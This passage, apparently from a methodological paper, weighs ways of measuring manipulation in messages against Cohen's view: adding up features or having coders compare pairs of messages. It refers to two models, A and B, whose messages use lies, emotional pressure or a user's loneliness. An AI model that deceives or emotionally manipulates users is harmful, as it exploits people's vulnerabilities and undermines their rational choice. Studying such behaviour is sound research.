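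Adding up the features would also depart from Cohen's view that people perceive which combinations amount to manipulation. Cohen offers no formula for working it out. Several of the features overlap, so a message that plays on a user's loneliness might get one point for exploiting a vulnerability, another for getting into the user's head and a third for bypassing rational control.

Comparing messages in pairs would suit his view better. Coders would read two messages in context and decide which is more manipulative, and the researcher would use many of these choices to rank all the messages. Coders often find it easier to compare two things than to place one on a scale, and nobody would have to decide where manipulation begins. But the ranking would depend on what the coders consider manipulative. Coders who objected mainly to lies might rank model B's messages as the most manipulative, while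 coders who objected mainly to emotional pressure might choose model A's.
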